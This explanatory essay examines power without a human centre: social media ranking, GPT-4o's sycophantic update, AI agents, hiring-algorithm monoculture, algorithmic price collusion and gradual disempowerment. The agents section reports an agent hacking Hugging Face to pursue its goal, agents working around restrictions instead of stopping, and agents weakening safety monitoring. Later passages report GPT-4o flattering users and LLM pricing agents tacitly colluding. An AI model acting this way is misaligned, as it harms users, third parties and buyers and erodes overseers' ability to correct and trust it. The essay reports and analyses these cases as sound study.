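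Perhaps no one planned the slant. Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier research that found Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, years before Elon Musk bought the platform. But the owners before and after the sale could have measured the slant and changed the ranking, so by Lukes's test they held the power whether or not they wanted this result.

### When developers are surprised

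On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter users, praising bad ideas and encouraging their doubts and anger. OpenAI later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signals that kept flattery in check. People tend to like being agreed with, so training on their ratings could make the model flatter them without anyone at OpenAI intending it, even though the company's Model Spec already prohibited flattery.

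OpenAI failed to foresee the behaviour, but it started to withdraw the update after three days and corrected the problem, at least for later conversations. Some of its testers had said before the release that the model seemed slightly off, but the other tests looked good and OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. The case is quite close to that of Lukes's drug company, which could have discovered the danger but did not, and it is a poor example of an owner losing control of a machine.

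Agents are a more serious problem for the reply that AI systems are only tools. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using software such as a web browser or a programming environment. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that, during testing, one of its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* mentions this as a case of a model bypassing safeguards to pursue the goal it had been given. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, reported in October that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping. OpenAI also described agents that had weakened its safety monitoring.

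We cannot tell from such disclosures how common this behaviour is, because companies find only what their checks pick up. Anthropic called the effects of its own cases minimal, and it was still able to intervene by suspending live internet access for its internal tests. But an agent may finish acting before anyone reads the log, and a company cannot undo a break-in the way it can withdraw an update. An agent that weakens the monitoring also makes itself harder for its owner to correct.

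### A feed ranker, a chatbot and an agent

| | Can it substantially affect people? | Could it have done otherwise? | Is it outside everyone's effective control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Feed ranker** | Yes, across a population, though most individuals only a little | In a thin sense, since it selects posts by a score | No. The company can change the ranking for everyone |
| **Chatbot** | Yes, through advice and refusals | Yes, since it can answer most requests in many ways | Mostly not. The company can retrain or withdraw it, but cannot foresee every answer |
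| **Agent** | Yes, if people give it access to things that matter | Yes, since it chooses its own means | Sometimes, until somebody notices and stops it |

The feed ranker fails the third condition. Its effects on opinion may outlast any correction, but people decide what it should predict and can replace it whenever they like, so the power belongs to the company.

The chatbot is closer to the police officer. Its developer has most of the power, but the model has some wherever the developer leaves a decision to its judgement or fails to train its behaviour. The model's power may be small in any one conversation, but its copies talk to millions of people and share the same tendencies. An official who flatters people too much affects only those who come to that office, whereas GPT-4o's excessive flattery affected everyone who used the update. Lazar's phrase "pretty clear cases" still seems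 too strong for a chatbot that its developer runs and can withdraw. A developer cannot withdraw a model that anyone can download, but whoever runs a copy can usually switch it off.

Only agents sometimes meet all three conditions, and so far only for short periods. Neorepublicans care about the capacity to control, and an owner who could stop an agent has that capacity even when not watching it. But the capacity is of little use if the agent finishes before anyone could react, or if it has disabled the alarm. While the owner cannot effectively intervene, the agent has power over the people it affects, much as Pettit's mugger has power over a victim only while the opportunity lasts. The owner has also exercised power by choosing to give the agent access to other people's systems.

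## When many employers use the same hiring model

One company can change a feed or a chatbot for every user, but hiring has no such centre because each employer decides whom to interview. Many employers, however, buy their screening software from the same few suppliers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2023 more than 60 per cent of the hundred largest American companies, and eight of the ten largest federal agencies, used algorithms from a single supplier, HireVue. When many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms, researchers call it *algorithmic monoculture*. The name comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole region's harvest if every farmer plants the same crop. If employers' separate choices of software together shut some people out of work, those people may be subject to a power that no single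 employer has.

### Purple shoelaces

Creel and Hellman (2022) argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that a hiring manager who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is foolish but wrongs nobody. They call a decision arbitrary if it fails to serve the employer's aims. An applicant who complains about arbitrariness is therefore asking the employer to pursue its own interests more efficiently, and it is hard to see why the employer would owe her that. An employer who rejects her because of her race does wrong her, but not because the decision is arbitrary.

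Software can spread such a quirk to thousands of employers. Programs that learn from examples sometimes pick up accidental patterns. One image classifier recognised wolves by the snow in the background, because people often photograph wolves in winter. If the few Williams College graduates in a hiring program's training data happened to be poor employees, the program might reject everyone who studied there. A Williams graduate can apply elsewhere if only one employer uses the program, but if most do, she loses access to a large part of working life. Creel and Hellman think that excluding someone on this scale requires a justification, which an arbitrary rule cannot provide. They add that even an accurate rule may not be justified, because the benefit to companies may not be a strong enough reason to keep someone out of most jobs.

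They would like the law to stop one company's algorithms from dominating a whole sector, but they doubt this would be enough. Rival companies often train their programs on the same data, especially where good data are expensive. Medical researchers, for example, have trained deep learning systems mostly on patients from California, Massachusetts and New York. Programs from different companies could therefore make the same mistakes about the same people.

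### How a better algorithm can leave every firm worse off

Employers can lose from monoculture too. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove that firms sharing an algorithm can all hire worse people, even when the algorithm is more accurate than any firm's own recruiters and each firm has reason to adopt it. In their model, two firms each want one employee. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own recruiters or the shared algorithm. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate still available.

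In an example with invented numbers, three candidates are worth $200,000, $100,000 and nothing to whichever firm hires them. In one of several models of ranking error that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, a ranking becomes less likely with each pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order. In this example, each such pair multiplies a ranking's probability by 0.5 for recruiters and by 0.46 for the algorithm. The recruiters then put the best candidate first 57 per cent of the time, and the algorithm 60 per cent. The table shows the expected value of a firm's hire.

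| | The other firm uses its own recruiters | The other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **This firm uses its own recruiters** | $124,100 | $122,900 |
| **This firm uses the algorithm** | $127,700 | $123,600 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both adopt it. Each then expects $123,600, although it would have expected $124,100 if both had kept their recruiters.

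The loss comes from the second hire. If both firms use the same list, the one that hires second has to take the next name on it, and any mistake in the list affects both. Recruiters who have not seen the list provide a second opinion. In this example, the algorithm makes the first hire worth about $4,300 more on average, but the second worth about $5,400 less.

Neither firm chose this result, and a firm that gives up the algorithm on its own can't escape it. But the loss is tiny here, and Kleinberg and Raghavan report small losses in their own examples. In one, the firms' hires are worth about 4 per cent less than if both had used recruiters. In another, with three firms, each firm's hire is worth 0.551 instead of 0.552. Under some other assumptions about mistakes, sharing an algorithm makes no difference.

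Later models are mostly reassuring about employers. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the loss in a similar hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare. In *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture*, Baek, Bastani and Chen (2025) show that results can improve greatly when firms account for their competitors instead of just following the algorithm's recommendations. The case against monoculture therefore depends mainly on its effects on applicants.

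### Four million applications

pymetrics was a company that screened job applicants using online games. Bommasani and colleagues, who include Creel, obtained its records of 4,197,168 applications, which 3,372,132 people made to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Under their agreement, pymetrics could not veto the findings.

Applicants played 12 or 16 games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thought. pymetrics trained its models to distinguish at least 50 of an employer's current staff in a role from random people in its database. The model scored each applicant between 0 and 1 and recommended those who scored above 0.5, on average 58 per cent of applicants. Bommasani and colleagues treat the rest as rejected, because the average position attracted about 2,400 applications, too many for people to read.

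pymetrics kept the results of the games for 330 days and reused them if the applicant applied for another position. So one bad afternoon could count against somebody at several employers for most of a year. In addition, 42 of the models served more than one company, so a few people who thought they were getting two separate evaluations received the same score twice.

*Systemic rejection* means that every employer a person applies to rejects that person. Some of this would happen even if employers decided independently. If four employers each reject 42 per cent of their applicants, the chance that all four reject the same person is

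0.42 × 0.42 × 0.42 × 0.42 ≈ 0.03

or about 3 per cent. Bommasani and colleagues calculated their baseline in this way, but from the actual rejection rates of the positions that people had applied to. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10 per cent received no recommendation. Of those who applied to ten, 4 per cent received none. The observed rate was above the baseline for every number of applications they examined.

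The 4 per cent figure for ten positions represents about 21 people, because only 522 applicants applied to exactly ten. About 84 per cent of applicants applied only once. The result for four positions is more reliable because it comes from 35,712 people.

These people may simply have applied for the wrong jobs. To test this, Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics run its models on a random sample of applicants, which gave usable results for 939 people and 495 models. Each of the 939 would have received at least 52 recommendations. Since nobody applies for every job, the researchers also simulated people who applied only to positions that had attracted some of the same applicants as the ones they had really chosen. These people would have needed 25 applications to reduce the risk of systemic rejection below one in a thousand, compared with ten if the models had decided independently.

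For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms. These firms used a mixture of people and software. Systemic rejection was about as common as it would be if the firms had decided independently. For example, among invented applicants with 20 applications each, 0.5 per cent heard from no firm, compared with a predicted 0.4 per cent.

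This comparison is weaker than it looks because the economists designed their applications to be about equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability. Ten employers who independently assess someone who is bad at the job may all reject that person, even if they share no software. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent measure of applicants' quality. They show convincingly that rejections by pymetrics models were correlated, but not how much of the correlation was due to the shared games and methods and how much to real differences between applicants.

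Their results on race do not depend on this question. American regulators may investigate if an employer selects one group at less than four-fifths of the rate for the most-selected group and the gap is statistically significant. Across all applications, the models recommended 52.5 per cent of Black and 58.3 per cent of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the four-fifths threshold. But this total can hide differences between jobs. If a supplier recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses, the totals for men and women might still match.

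When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, 10.6 per cent of positions failed the test for Black applicants and 5.3 per cent failed it for Asian applicants. These positions received about 26 per cent of applications from Black applicants and 15 per cent of those from Asian applicants. If the models for these positions had recommended every group at the highest group's rate, they would have recommended another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants. These differences remained even though pymetrics tried to remove them from each model. Failing the test does not prove that an employer broke the law. Only about 40 per cent of applicants had stated their race.

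All of this concerns one supplier with an unusual method, so the figures may be different for software that reads CVs.

### Counting jobs instead of rejections

The records also cover only recommendations, not hires, and hires matter most to Hedden and Raghavan (2026) in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. Raghavan had helped prove that monoculture can harm firms, but he and the philosopher Brian Hedden think critics have exaggerated its dangers. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will not get one, whether or not the employers share an algorithm. A candidate who comes second at one firm may be the best one left when the next firm hires.

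Hedden and Raghavan use an example with three candidates, A, B and C, and two firms that hire one person each to show that it is a mistake to think separate algorithms are still safer for each candidate. The mistaken argument is that one bad ranking from a shared algorithm is enough to leave you without a job, whereas separate algorithms would all have to put you last.

There are six ways to rank three candidates. If both firms use the same ranking, C goes without a job only when C comes last, which happens in 2 of the 6 rankings. If each firm has its own ranking, there are 6 × 6 = 36 combinations. Firm 1 hires first.

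| Firm 1 hires | Rankings in which it does so | Rankings by Firm 2 that leave C out | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 (those with B above C) | 6 |
| B | 2 | 3 (those with A above C) | 6 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 0 |

C gets no job in 12 of the 36 combinations, or one in three, the same as with a shared ranking. Separate algorithms make it less likely that both employers rank C last, but C can now be left without a job without being last on both lists.

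This count treats all rankings as equally likely, which real ones are not. Hedden and Raghavan find that whether sharing an algorithm makes it more likely that a whole group is shut out depends on which algorithms are available. If every available algorithm put some group at the very bottom, a shared one would be sure to shut out a whole group, while separate ones might not. If none did, a shared algorithm would not shut out a whole group, but an unlucky combination of separate ones still could.

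The pymetrics study and this defence are mostly compatible. Hedden and Raghavan do not deny that firms with the same software will tend to reject the same people, and Bommasani and colleagues do not show that total unemployment rises. They disagree about whether it matters that software screens someone out everywhere before a person has looked at the application. Creel argues in unpublished work that such an applicant never had a chance. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a sports team that misses the playoffs still had a chance at the championship when the season began. They also think that being considered by a recruiter is often worth little to someone who does not get the job.

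That seems right about a single round of hiring, but it matters more whether the same people are rejected round after round. Hedden and Raghavan reply that any decent algorithm will take account of new qualifications and recent work, and that separate algorithms can also keep rejecting the same people. If two firms each hire one person, and one ranks the candidates A, B, C while the other ranks them C, B, A, then B gets no job. B is rejected again the next year even if both firms reverse their rankings.

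This is a good defence of what a shared algorithm could be, but pymetrics reused the same game results for 330 days. Long unemployment drains people's savings and damages their health, so even if the number of people out of work stays the same, one person being unemployed for a year is worse than twelve people being unemployed for a month each. The fixed number of jobs is also only an approximation, because if every firm pursues the same few candidates, some may fail to fill their positions.

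### Random choices and plural algorithms

Creel and Hellman propose using randomness to break up systemic rejection. They imagine 1,000 applicants, ten of them qualified. One model picks all ten except Juan, and another picks all ten except Alice. Each makes one mistake, so an employer has no reason to prefer either. If every firm uses the first model, Juan never gets an interview. If each of five firms picks one of the two models at random, the chance that all five reject him is 1 in 32, or about 3 per cent. Alice runs the same risk, but neither is certain to be rejected by every firm. Equally good models that disagree are common enough to have their own literature, and Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, found 80 papers on them.

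In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) argue more broadly that fairness often requires randomness when there is not enough of something for everyone who deserves it. They draw on the philosopher John Broome's view that people with equal claims to something indivisible should have equal chances of getting it, and that people with somewhat weaker claims should have smaller chances rather than none. Hedden and Raghavan object that Broome gives no argument for the second part, and that fairness may require giving the job to the best candidate. Their objection has some force where one candidate is clearly better, but very little in the case of Juan and Alice, where the employer loses nothing by randomizing and would otherwise make the same mistake about the same person every time.

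Randomness in training cannot help people about whom the data contain no information. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask whether several accurate models trained on one dataset can avoid all failing the same person. They can if the mistakes come from chance during training, since another run may turn out differently. But suppose a group of qualified people makes up one in 1,000 of the population. A random dataset of 1,000 records has a 37 per cent chance of containing none of them (0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times), and every model trained on it may then reject them. Reducing that chance to 1 per cent would take about 4,600 records.

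Another remedy is to have many different assessments. Creel (2025), in *Ethics of Algorithmic Monoculture and Systemic Exclusion*, a talk at MIT, observed that people at least tend to make different mistakes from one another. Hedden and Raghavan point out that recruiters share some biases, such as overrating attractive candidates and underrating those with foreign accents. But they accept that separate algorithms have advantages over a single one of similar quality, because firms then have more information between them and are more likely to try out candidates whom a single program would have overlooked.

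In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms with separate estimates hired better people than firms that shared one estimate. Firms did best when they shared the average of all the separate estimates. But somebody would first have to produce those estimates, and Hedden and Raghavan admit that this may defeat the purpose of having an algorithm. In practice, therefore, the case for using different algorithms is stronger than their title suggests. The main drawback is that discrimination would be harder for outsiders to detect. Bommasani and colleagues could compare the same applicants across 156 employers only because one company had kept all the records.

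### Who holds the power?

Suppose someone applied to ten employers through pymetrics and received no recommendation. Each employer helped shape its own model by choosing the staff used to train it, and could have interviewed her anyway. Any of them could have ended her systemic rejection, much as Bart in the River case needs only one of the two factories to stop dumping, but none knew that the other nine had turned her down.

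pymetrics was in a position to know. It had the records of every application, decided how long to reuse the results of the games, and could have changed its models. It could also have made the calculation that Bommasani and colleagues made later. By the test Lukes applied to the drug company, it therefore had power over the pattern whether or not it wanted anyone to fail everywhere. This power was limited, since employers decided what to do with the recommendations and everyone in the simulation would have received some. In Lazar's terms, it had a fairly low degree and narrow scope but affected more than three million people.

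The employers also come close to Jaarte's description of a diffuse collective, because they share a tendency to drop applicants with low scores that applicants cannot control. The description fits best where employers used the same model, since elsewhere ten employers were responding to ten different scores. The description would be more useful if the employers had bought software from rival suppliers who had all trained their models on the same data. No company would then see all the rejections or be able to correct the pattern alone. Creel and Hellman expect such cases, but records from a single supplier cannot show how common they are.

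So nobody decided most of the individual cases, and probably nobody intended the overall pattern, but someone could have changed it. It is less clear whether a supplier is responsible for such a pattern, and the lawsuit against Workday, another maker of hiring software, has brought a similar question before an American court. The two firms in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model come closer to having no one in charge, because each is stuck with the algorithm as long as the other uses it. Even there, the supplier could give the firms different but equally accurate rankings, if its data are good enough to produce them.

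## When pricing algorithms raise prices without an agreement

When employers buy their screening software from one company, that company could change the overall pattern. Sellers who let software set their prices may have no supplier in common, yet buyers can still end up paying more everywhere. Economists call it *tacit collusion* when competitors keep prices high without an agreement because each expects the others to answer a price cut with cuts of their own. In *algorithmic collusion*, pricing programs reach the same result although nobody designed them to.

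### Two programs that learn by trial and error

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulates a market with two sellers. Each seller has a separate program that sets its price using a simple method called Q-learning. In every period, the two programs simultaneously choose one of 15 prices, and each then gets data on both prices and its own profit. The programs cannot exchange messages, and they start with no information about how customers respond to prices.

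Each program keeps a table with a row for every pair of prices the two sellers could have charged in the last period (15 × 15 = 225) and a column for each price it could charge next. Each of the 3,375 entries estimates how much profit that price will bring in the long run. In the version that Calvano and colleagues studied most closely, the program updates the entry it has just used like this:

new estimate = 0.85 × old estimate + 0.15 × (profit this period + 0.95 × best estimate for the next period)

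At first the program picks prices at random. As time passes, it more and more often picks the price with the highest estimate.

To judge the result, we need two benchmarks. The *competitive profit* is what each seller earns when neither could gain in a single period by changing its own price. The *monopoly profit* is what each would earn if one owner set both prices to make the total profit as large as possible. The usual measure of collusion is

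Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

It is 0 under full competition and 1 for a perfect cartel. Suppose the simulated market has 100 potential customers and each unit costs the seller 1. The competitive price is then about 1.47, at which each seller earns 22.29, and the monopoly price is about 1.93, at which each earns 33.75. If both programs settle on a price of 1.78, each earns 32.30, so

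Δ = (32.30 − 22.29) / (33.75 − 22.29) = 10.01 / 11.46 ≈ 0.87

Calvano and colleagues found values of Δ between 0.70 and 0.90, depending on how fast the programs learned and how much they experimented. Δ averaged 0.85 in the main version, but fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four.

To check whether prices were high only because the programs had learned badly, Calvano and colleagues took programs whose prices had settled, forced one to cut its price for a single period, and watched how the other responded. In the example above, a seller that cuts its price from 1.78 to 1.58 earns about 35.5 in that period, a gain of 3.2. The other program then drops to about 1.54, the first stays near that level, and each earns only about 25. Prices usually returned to their earlier level within five to seven periods. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the cut reduced the seller's overall profit.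 Programs with no memory of past prices, which cannot respond to a cut, ended up close to the competitive price. This is good evidence that the expected response to a cut kept prices high.

Learning took an average of 850,000 periods with mid-range settings, or 97 years for a shop that changed its prices every hour, although the programs began to raise prices much earlier. Because learning was so slow, many economists doubted that the result mattered outside simulations.

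### Language models as price setters

A language model does not need this training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two copies of GPT-4 in the same simulated market for 300 periods. Each copy received the prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 periods, along with notes it had written in the previous period. Its instructions were to maximise the seller's long-run profit, and they did not mention collusion.

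Fish and colleagues tried two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. The first added that the model should not take actions that "undermine profitability". The second added a reminder that a price below the competitor's usually leads to more sales. Both versions produced prices above the competitive level. The first led to much higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and to profits close to the monopoly profit. The main findings also held for GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

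Fish and colleagues suggest that concern about price wars is part of the explanation. Under the first version, the models' notes more often mentioned avoiding price wars. To test whether the notes affected prices, the researchers returned to an early period of each run and replaced the notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. This raised the next price by about 5 per cent of the monopoly markup, the gap between the monopoly price and the cost. A sentence about undercutting the competitor lowered the price by about as much.

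The notes affect prices, but they leave most of the effect unexplained. The increase is less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive price and the monopoly price, and only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the notes mentioned price wars. However, a model may behave cautiously without writing down why.

The size of the effect also depends on the model. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1. With the first version of the instructions, 76 per cent of runs ended above the competitive price, compared with 29 per cent with the second. Adding a warning to the instructions lowered prices, but not to the competitive level.

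A shopkeeper would be unlikely to guess that one harmless-looking sentence could make such a difference, and asking the model would not help. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it said it would not.

### German petrol stations

The best-known field evidence comes from Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017. Stations there have to disclose their prices, so a program can follow every change a rival makes. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, had no list of the stations that used the software and had to infer it from their behaviour. Two of them describe the method in a summary with the same main title, Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. They looked for sudden changes in four things:

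- how many times a day the station changed its price;
- how quickly it responded to rivals;
- how its prices responded to the price of crude oil;
- how they responded to local weather.

A station counted as a user if at least two of these changed within four weeks. About a fifth of stations qualified, most of them in the summer of 2017.

Stations that buy pricing software may differ from other stations in other ways. Assad and colleagues therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, since head offices often help to pay for new technology. This method would give misleading results if head offices had changed something else about pricing at the same time.

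On average, the software raised margins by about 15 per cent, but stations without a local rival gained nothing. They should have gained too if the software were simply better at judging what drivers would pay. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software, and then by almost 40 per cent, for example from 8 cents a litre to about 11. Stations in these markets also became quicker to match a rival's price cut, but no quicker to follow a price rise.

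All of this fits the simulations well, but Assad and colleagues could not see which software each station used. Two rivals using programs from different companies may have ended up in the situation Calvano and colleagues simulated. If two rivals shared a supplier, its program might have coordinated their prices using data from both. Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence that any software company or petrol brand broke the rules.

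### What weakens the effect

In most of the simulations, every seller uses the same program with the same goal. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied the goal, using another DeepSeek model. The instructions for a "patient" seller were to maximise profit over a long period, and those for a "short-sighted" seller were to maximise it over a short one.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
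|---|---|
| Two patient sellers | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two patient sellers, one with less data on its rival's past prices | 7% |
| Two patient sellers, one with a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient sellers | 36% |
| Four patient sellers | 11% |
| Five patient sellers | 3% |

Differences in goals and data reduced the effect, but a difference in model size did not, because the smaller model followed the larger one's price. Three sellers did even better than two, so adding competitors does not necessarily protect buyers.

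*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested cheap models from four companies in markets with four sellers. When all four sellers used the same model, Δ was 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini and 0.24 for DeepSeek. Sellers using GPT captured none of the monopoly gain, but their customers were no better off, because prices drifted above even the monopoly level and drove them away. Δ measures profit, so it can be low either when prices are competitive or when they are far above the monopoly level.

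Mixing the models did not generally reduce collusion. Mixed markets with Gemini, which started with the highest prices, were more collusive than the corresponding single-model markets, while mixed markets with Claude were less collusive. Only the market with one seller of each kind was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Among the three models that colluded, the one that pushed prices up gained the least, because the others charged a few cents less and took its customers. A court that looked for the seller that led prices upwards would therefore miss those that profited most.

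*Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) also offers a theoretical argument against the effect. Earlier research suggested that sellers might keep prices high by using programs that ignore their rivals' prices. The paper proves that in its model a seller does better by taking rivals' prices into account, and that if all sellers do so, prices become competitive. But apart from some random experimentation, the programs in the model choose whatever price brings the most revenue in the current period. Because they don't consider how rivals might later respond to a price cut, the proof does not apply to the kind of collusion that Calvano and colleagues found.

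In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) had 300 participants play a pricing game in pairs. Each participant chose a whole-number price from 0 to 5, and 60 simulated customers bought from the cheaper seller if the price was no more than 4. A hundred participants set all their prices themselves. Another hundred could let a program set their prices for a whole game. The program had already learned to charge 4 and to drop to 1 in response to any price cut. The remaining hundred could use the program's recommendations but override them.

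In the first of five games, the average market price was 2.52 without a program and 3.16 when participants could hand over control to one. By the last game, it was 3.12 without a program, 2.72 when participants could hand over control, and 2.22 when they could get recommendations. When both players handed over control, the price stayed at 4 throughout. But after the first game, this happened in only about a quarter of the markets, since many participants preferred to set their own prices and often undercut the program. Those with recommendations often overrode them.

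This agrees with the German finding that prices rise only if every rival uses the software. Outside the laboratory, however, most customers let the software run without intervening, according to the companies that sell it, and a station manager who does that won't be tempted to undercut rivals. The laboratory result is therefore much less reassuring about businesses that leave pricing to the software than about those where managers pay attention to each price.

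### Agreements and shared data

Competition law in most countries forbids competitors to agree on prices, but it generally allows a seller to charge a high price, or to watch a rival's prices and respond to them. Clark and Ershov conclude that a company which adopts pricing software on its own breaks no law in most jurisdictions, even if prices then rise. Authorities have practical reasons to look for an agreement, since high prices can have innocent causes and nobody can inspect the pricing rule in a manager's head. Investigators therefore look for messages and meetings, but two learning programs leave no such evidence.

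Some economists have proposed that authorities test pricing programs in simulated markets and ban those that punish price cuts. This could work for a program like the ones Calvano and colleagues built, because researchers can read off what it would do in each of 225 situations. With a language model, they can only observe its responses, which may change with the seller's instructions. It is also hard to decide which responses to ban, because customers want sellers to match a rival's lower price.

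The American cases against RealPage, a Texas company that sells rent-setting software, differ from Calvano and colleagues' simulation, in which each program has access only to its own profit and public prices. According to Mondaq's *DOJ Signals Increased Antitrust Scrutiny of Algorithmic Pricing in Willow Bridge Decision*, the US Department of Justice alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage confidential data about their leases, which its software used to recommend rents to all of them. Investigators could therefore point to something the landlords had done together through a shared supplier.

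The Department of Justice sued RealPage in August 2024 and announced a settlement in November 2025. The department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) says the settlement prohibits RealPage's software from using competitively sensitive information to set rents. Fortune (2025) reported that RealPage would pay no damages and admit no wrongdoing. According to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026), the software may no longer use competitors' non-public data to recommend rents, and RealPage may no longer train its models on data from active leases. These terms remove the shared data but would not stop programs from learning to respond to one another's advertised rents.

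Several claims against RealPage remain open. *DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't End States' Antitrust Claims* (Perlman, 2026) reports that on 1 October 2026 a federal court in North Carolina refused to dismiss state authorities' claims against the company. Two weeks later, a judge in Tennessee approved settlements worth $359.9 million between renters and 41 landlords, who deny having done anything illegal. The renters' case against RealPage continues, according to Realtid's *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell*. The settlements do not decide whether the landlords' conduct was illegal, and a legal expert says in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) that they are not necessarily the final word on algorithmic pricing.

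Courts disagree about how much competitors must do together before it counts as an agreement. In the summer of 2026, a federal appeals court revived a case against Atlantic City casino-hotels that used a common pricing platform, which widened its disagreement with another appeals court. In its case against Willow Bridge, a large apartment manager that used RealPage, the Department of Justice maintains that it needs no evidence of direct communication between competitors. New Jersey has passed two laws that directly regulate rent-setting algorithms and *surveillance pricing*. Mondaq reports that these American disputes involve competitors who give their data to the same platform. The law still largely does not cover sellers who use separate programs and only public data.

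### Who raised the price?

When a program changes the price of petrol several times a day, nobody decides the individual prices. The evidence also supports the second meaning of "no human centre", that nobody intended the overall pattern. The simulations show that this can happen, and the German study suggests that it does happen, provided the rivals used separate programs. RealPage is a poor example, because the landlords knew they were giving their data to a common supplier, and the government's complaint was about how they used the result.

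The third meaning, that nobody can change the pattern, does not apply here. In Germany, one station that did not use the software was enough to keep margins from rising, so any one of the local rivals could presumably bring them down again by giving it up. Unlike the firms in Kleinberg and Raghavan's hiring model, which were stuck with an algorithm that made them all worse off, these sellers are free to stop but don't want to because the software is profitable. Marx thought the market rules even the owners of firms, but here the software relieves owners of some of the market's pressure, and buyers pay higher prices as a result.

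The buyers are in much the same position as the fisherman Bart. The sellers share a tendency to answer price cuts with price cuts, which makes them a diffuse collective in Jaarte's sense, and no buyer can do anything about it. Jaarte would call this domination only if it affected basic liberties, which is easier to argue for a city's rents than for a few extra cents on a litre of petrol.

On the fourth meaning, the law often holds nobody answerable when there is neither an agreement nor shared data. But people chose to install the software and set it to maximise profit, and since 2020 they have been able to read about what may follow. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, an official at the Department of Justice, who said in 2026 that "The model did it" does not count as complying with the law. A small shopkeeper may have no way of finding out how the program will behave against a competitor's,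 but the company that sells it can find out before putting it on sale, by having two copies compete in a simulated market and checking the resulting price.

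## Whether people could lose influence without anyone taking it

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that if AI systems take over most of the work in companies, ministries and the media, people could slowly lose influence over all three without anyone intending it. A petrol station can give up its pricing software and let a manager set the prices again, but the paper argues that whole societies may lose the option of returning to human control. Someone could change the feeds, hiring models and pricing programs in use today, whereas nobody could change the pattern of gradual disempowerment if it happened.

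### Why institutions need people

Kulveit and colleagues see two reasons why economies, cultures and states do a fair amount of what people want. People deliberately steer them by voting, striking, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people to function. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason matters more, although it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society whose institutions could function without people.

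People in rich countries can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work for wages, and customers can pay for it because others want their work. In the United States, labour's share of national output has stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of it. If AI did most of the work, less of the money would reach workers, and companies would have less reason to make what people want.

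States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator needs police who will follow orders. Governments funded mainly by oil money, which political scientists call *rentier states*, depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar from governments funded mainly by taxes on AI companies. Suppose a government raises $80 billion a year from people's wages and spending and $20 billion from AI companies. A strike that cuts the first amount by a quarter costs it $20 billion. If the two amounts were reversed, the same strike would cost $5 billion. The strikers would have lost three-quarters of their leverage, even if the government had made up their lost wages in full.

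Ideas, too, have always needed people to spread them, and an ideology that ruined its believers tended to disappear with them. AI systems could keep such ideas in circulation. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a volatile, hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Another company's model, Llama 3.1, will behave like Sydney after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it is an early case of a personality spreading partly because AI models reproduce it easily.

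### How losses could spread

Companies, governments and individuals all have reasons to use more AI. A company that makes people approve every decision will be slower than its rivals, and a government may fear that its army will fall behind those of other countries. Lonely people may like an AI companion with endless patience. Students may stop training for work they expect AI to do, which leaves fewer people able to take that work back.

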